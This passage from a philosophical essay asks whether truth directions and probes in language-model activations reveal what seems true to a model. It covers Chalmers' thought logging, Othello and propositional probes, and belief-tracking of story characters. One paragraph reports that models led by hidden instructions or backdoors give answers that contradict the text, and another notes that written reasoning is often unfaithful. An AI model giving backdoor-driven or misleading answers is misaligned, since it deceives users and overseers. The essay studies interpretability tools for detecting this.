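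Each log entry needs both an attitude and a content. A system that represents the proposition that Australians are unsuccessful might believe it, want it to be true, or suppose it for the sake of argument, and these attitudes would lead to very different behaviour. A complete log is impossible if a system has infinitely many attitudes, as it may if believing $p$ also means believing "$p$ or $q$" for every $q$. Chalmers therefore suggests logging only the active attitudes or the most important ones, or letting researchers search for particular ones.

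Chalmers thinks that existing methods achieve parts of this. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on Othello and used probes to read from its activations which squares held which pieces. When they changed the activations so that a black piece registered as white, the network's moves suited the altered board. Chalmers thinks such interventions strengthen the case that the network has an attitude with that content. But the standard method needs a separate probe for each proposition, and to train the probe, the researcher has to know whether the proposition is true. It also isn't obvious how to extend probes from belief-like attitudes to goals.

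An Othello probe is tied to one content, such as there being a black piece on a certain square, whereas a truth direction gives a reading for any sentence a researcher presents. Researchers can therefore use it to search for beliefs, but only those they think to ask about. A truth direction is also read from activations, which Chalmers associates with active judgements. He places inactive beliefs, comparable to a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France, in the weights.

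Other methods can identify contents without being given a complete sentence to test. In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) first detected items such as names and occupations, then worked out which belonged together, for instance that Greg is a nurse. The probes were trained on simple English templates but also worked on short stories and Spanish translations. When hidden instructions, backdoors or gender bias led a model to contradict the text in its answers, the decoded propositions still matched the text. This method identifies the content but not the attitude, which may be a belief about Greg or just a record of what the text says about him.

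Sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into many simpler features, can find features that nobody specified in advance. Most of the features researchers can interpret correspond to concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. A log of these concepts would leave out a lot. Chalmers notes that "kill" and "humans" could both be active whether the system represents "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". He allows that some features might correspond to attitudes, such as uncertainty. A model's written reasoning is the closest thing to a readable log because its words can express both attitudes and contents, but it is often inaccurate and incomplete.

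Some philosophers doubt that this approach can succeed. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* argues that matching directions or circuits to everyday mental states is too fragile a method to answer the question. An interpretationist might add that several sets of beliefs and desires can explain a system's behaviour equally well, so there may be no single correct log. A truth direction could still be useful evidence, but both objections count against filling in the attitude column from a direction alone.

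### Almond milk and oat milk

A model can also represent what is true according to someone else. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) gave Mistral-7B-Instruct short stories, each followed by a statement. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a colleague swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in only one of the story's two versions.

| Does Noor see the swap? | Statement: the pitcher contains… | True in the story? | Does Noor believe it? |
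|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | almond milk | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | oat milk | No | No |
| No | almond milk | Yes | No |
| No | oat milk | No | Yes |

The researchers trained linear probes on the model's attention heads, using either of the last two columns as labels. Many heads carried information about what was true in the story. Probes on most heads did no better than chance at predicting what the character believed, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers reached accuracies above 80 per cent.

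The character's belief is harder to decode because it depends on a combination of facts. Let $o$ be 1 if the statement is true in the story and −1 if it is false, and let $s$ be 1 if she sees the swap and −1 if she doesn't. Her belief is then

$$b = o \times s$$

where 1 means that she believes the statement and −1 that she doesn't. As with the letter-counting probe for CCS, no weighted sum of $o$ and $s$ gives the right answers, so a linear probe can succeed only if the activations already represent the combination, or something equivalent.

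Zhu and colleagues also steered the model along a direction for "the character believes it, but it is false in the story". Mistral's accuracy on questions about the character's belief rose from 33 to 66 per cent when she had missed the change, and fell from 95 to 85 per cent when she had seen it. The share of stories for which the model got both versions right rose from 31 to 58 per cent, so steering did more than favour whichever answer was untrue. In a second model, DeepSeek-7B, that share hardly changed (37 to 38 per cent), so steering may have done little more than favour the untrue answer there.

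Researchers can decode from Mistral a label for what is true according to Noor, and this label can affect the model's answers. That isn't enough to say that the model itself thinks the pitcher contains oat milk, because it might use the label only to answer questions about Noor. The label would count as the model's own attitude only if it guided what the model treats as true.

Zhu and colleagues interpret the other label, for what is true in the story, as the model's own belief. This goes further than the experiment shows. A reader knows that the pitcher probably doesn't exist. She believes that, in the story, the pitcher contains almond milk, and she might believe nothing about real milk. The probe's label fits this belief, but it also fits a record of what the narrator has said.

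Language models might separate belief from reality by how they route information rather than by a direction. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) examines texts in which Anna thinks a cup is one colour but it is really another. Models then complete "Anna thinks the cup is", "In fact the cup is" or simply "The cup is". The paper locates the difference between belief and reality in the routing, while the colours share a slot. If so, a probe that reads only the slot could find a colour without finding whether it is the cup's real colour or the one Anna believes it to be.

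### Do truth directions have force?

Defenders of seemings usually say that a seeming presents its content as true, which gives the seeming a force that the content alone lacks. Tolhurst calls this force the feel of truth.

This force differs from the force of an assertion. "Chicago is in Canada" and "Toronto is in Canada" are both assertions, yet they get different readings on a truth direction. So the direction doesn't encode whether the writer is asserting something. If it encodes force at all, it must be the force the content has for the model.

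Some evidence supports this. The directions that Marks and Tegmark found appear when a model reads bare statements, without being asked whether they are true, and people's seemings also arise unprompted. Adding such a direction to the model's activations on a false statement also made it more likely to answer "TRUE". Late-layer activations at the prompt's last token translate directly into words like "true", so they may encode little more than the upcoming reply. But Marks and Tegmark changed activations earlier in the prompt, around the statement's full stop, and these are less likely to encode only the reply.

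However, asking the model whether a statement is correct changes the truth direction. The Müller-Lyer lines look unequal whether or not anyone asks about them, so we might expect a direction that encodes an appearance to stay the same when a question is added. But the model may still encode the appearance even if a newly trained probe finds a different direction. When Poulis and colleagues applied probes trained on bare statements to statements with a question, scores on simple city statements and their negations dropped sharply only in certain layers, while scores on the counting tasks were consistently much lower. The researchers did not analyse the models' answers, so their results can't show which direction is more closely connected to the model's verdict.

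A more serious problem is that the librarian can also choose between "TRUE" and "FALSE". A model might learn from the examples in the prompt to copy its internal label into the reply. Steering the label would then change the reply even if nothing seemed true to the model.

Ying and colleagues steered a model on factual questions, but the results don't look much like a change in what seems true. The effects were minimal when the model had initially favoured the wrong answer, and largest when it was already confident in the right one. The effective directions made the wrong answer less likely but left the probability of the right answer unchanged. The researchers also added the direction at every token, so they weren't raising the reading for one particular proposition.

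A better test would present the same proposition with different force, once asserted and once supposed. A researcher could compare "Toronto is in Canada" with "Suppose that Toronto is in Canada", and do the same with an invented claim, such as that a certain village mill burned down last year. To a person, the fact about Toronto still seems true when it is only supposed, while the claim about the mill may seem true only when someone asserts it. If a direction encodes how things seem to the model, then moving from assertion to supposition should lower its reading for the mill but not for Toronto. If it encodes what the text presents as true, both readings should fall. The researcher would also need to check that the word "suppose" doesn't shift every reading, whatever the claim.

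### If seemings are conscious

Bealer and Bengson hold that a seeming is a conscious experience. Experiments on truth directions cannot show that a language model has one, because a direction could persist against the model's considered judgement and incline it to agree even if the model had no conscious experience. On this view, a direction can at most encode the content of a seeming or be its functional counterpart, a state that plays the same role without any experience.

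This is a strong objection to calling a truth direction a seeming, and better probes won't answer it. Chalmers expects "consciousness logging" to be harder than thought logging for a similar reason. Even if we knew all of a system's computations, we still wouldn't know what, if anything, it experiences. To find out, we may need a scientific theory of how such processes give rise to consciousness.

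Activity in someone's visual cortex isn't an experience, any more than a list of numbers like a truth direction is, but neuroscientists can ask her whether two lines look unequal and compare her answer with the activity. Researchers have no trustworthy reports to compare with readings along a truth direction. A language model has learned how people describe appearances from the text they write, so output stating that something seems true to it is weak evidence that anything does.

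This gap doesn't arise if seemings are inclinations to believe and need not be conscious, as Earlenbaugh and Molyneux's view allows. Whether a direction encodes such an inclination depends on what the direction does, which researchers can test. But Sosa's later view has the same gap as Bealer's, because it treats the attraction to assent as conscious.

The Inclination View has its own difficulty, because only something that can have beliefs can be inclined to believe. *Language Without Propositions* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, argues that current models have no internal representation of propositions as things that can be true or false. If that is right, a push towards the word "TRUE" is not an inclination to believe anything. The propositional probes that worked in both English and Spanish suggest that models do represent contents independently of particular words,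 but they don't show that the models treat those contents as true.

Chalmers suggests that researchers avoid some of these disputes by using "generalized" propositional attitudes, defined so that a system can have them without having a mind. Even a thermostat could represent the temperature as 60 degrees and have the goal of making it 70. We could define a generalized seeming similarly, but a model would need both an appearance-like state and a judgement that can conflict with it. A thermostat with a stuck sensor wouldn't qualify, because it keeps registering the wrong temperature but has no considered judgement for this to conflict with.

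### What "candidate content" can mean

When language models process simple statements, their activations contain a pattern that correlates with truth across several subjects, and in some models changing this pattern affects how they label statements. Whether seemings are experiences or unconscious inclinations, the pattern isn't a seeming merely because a probe can read it. It also isn't the model's seeming if it only represents what a character believes or what the text says.

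The view that truth readings identify candidate contents of seemings is still defensible. Strictly, the candidate is what the statement says, and the direction only helps to pick it out. A high reading for "Toronto is in Canada" supports the claim that if anything seems true to the model as it processes the sentence, a good candidate is that Toronto is in Canada. This doesn't imply that the model has seemings, but further evidence can count against the claim. Noor's belief about the oat milk isn't a candidate, because the probe that detects it tracks her point of view. For "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor", the candidate is presumably that he did so in the story. If the reading for Toronto fell whenever the text merely supposed that Toronto is in Canada, the better candidate would be that the text says so.
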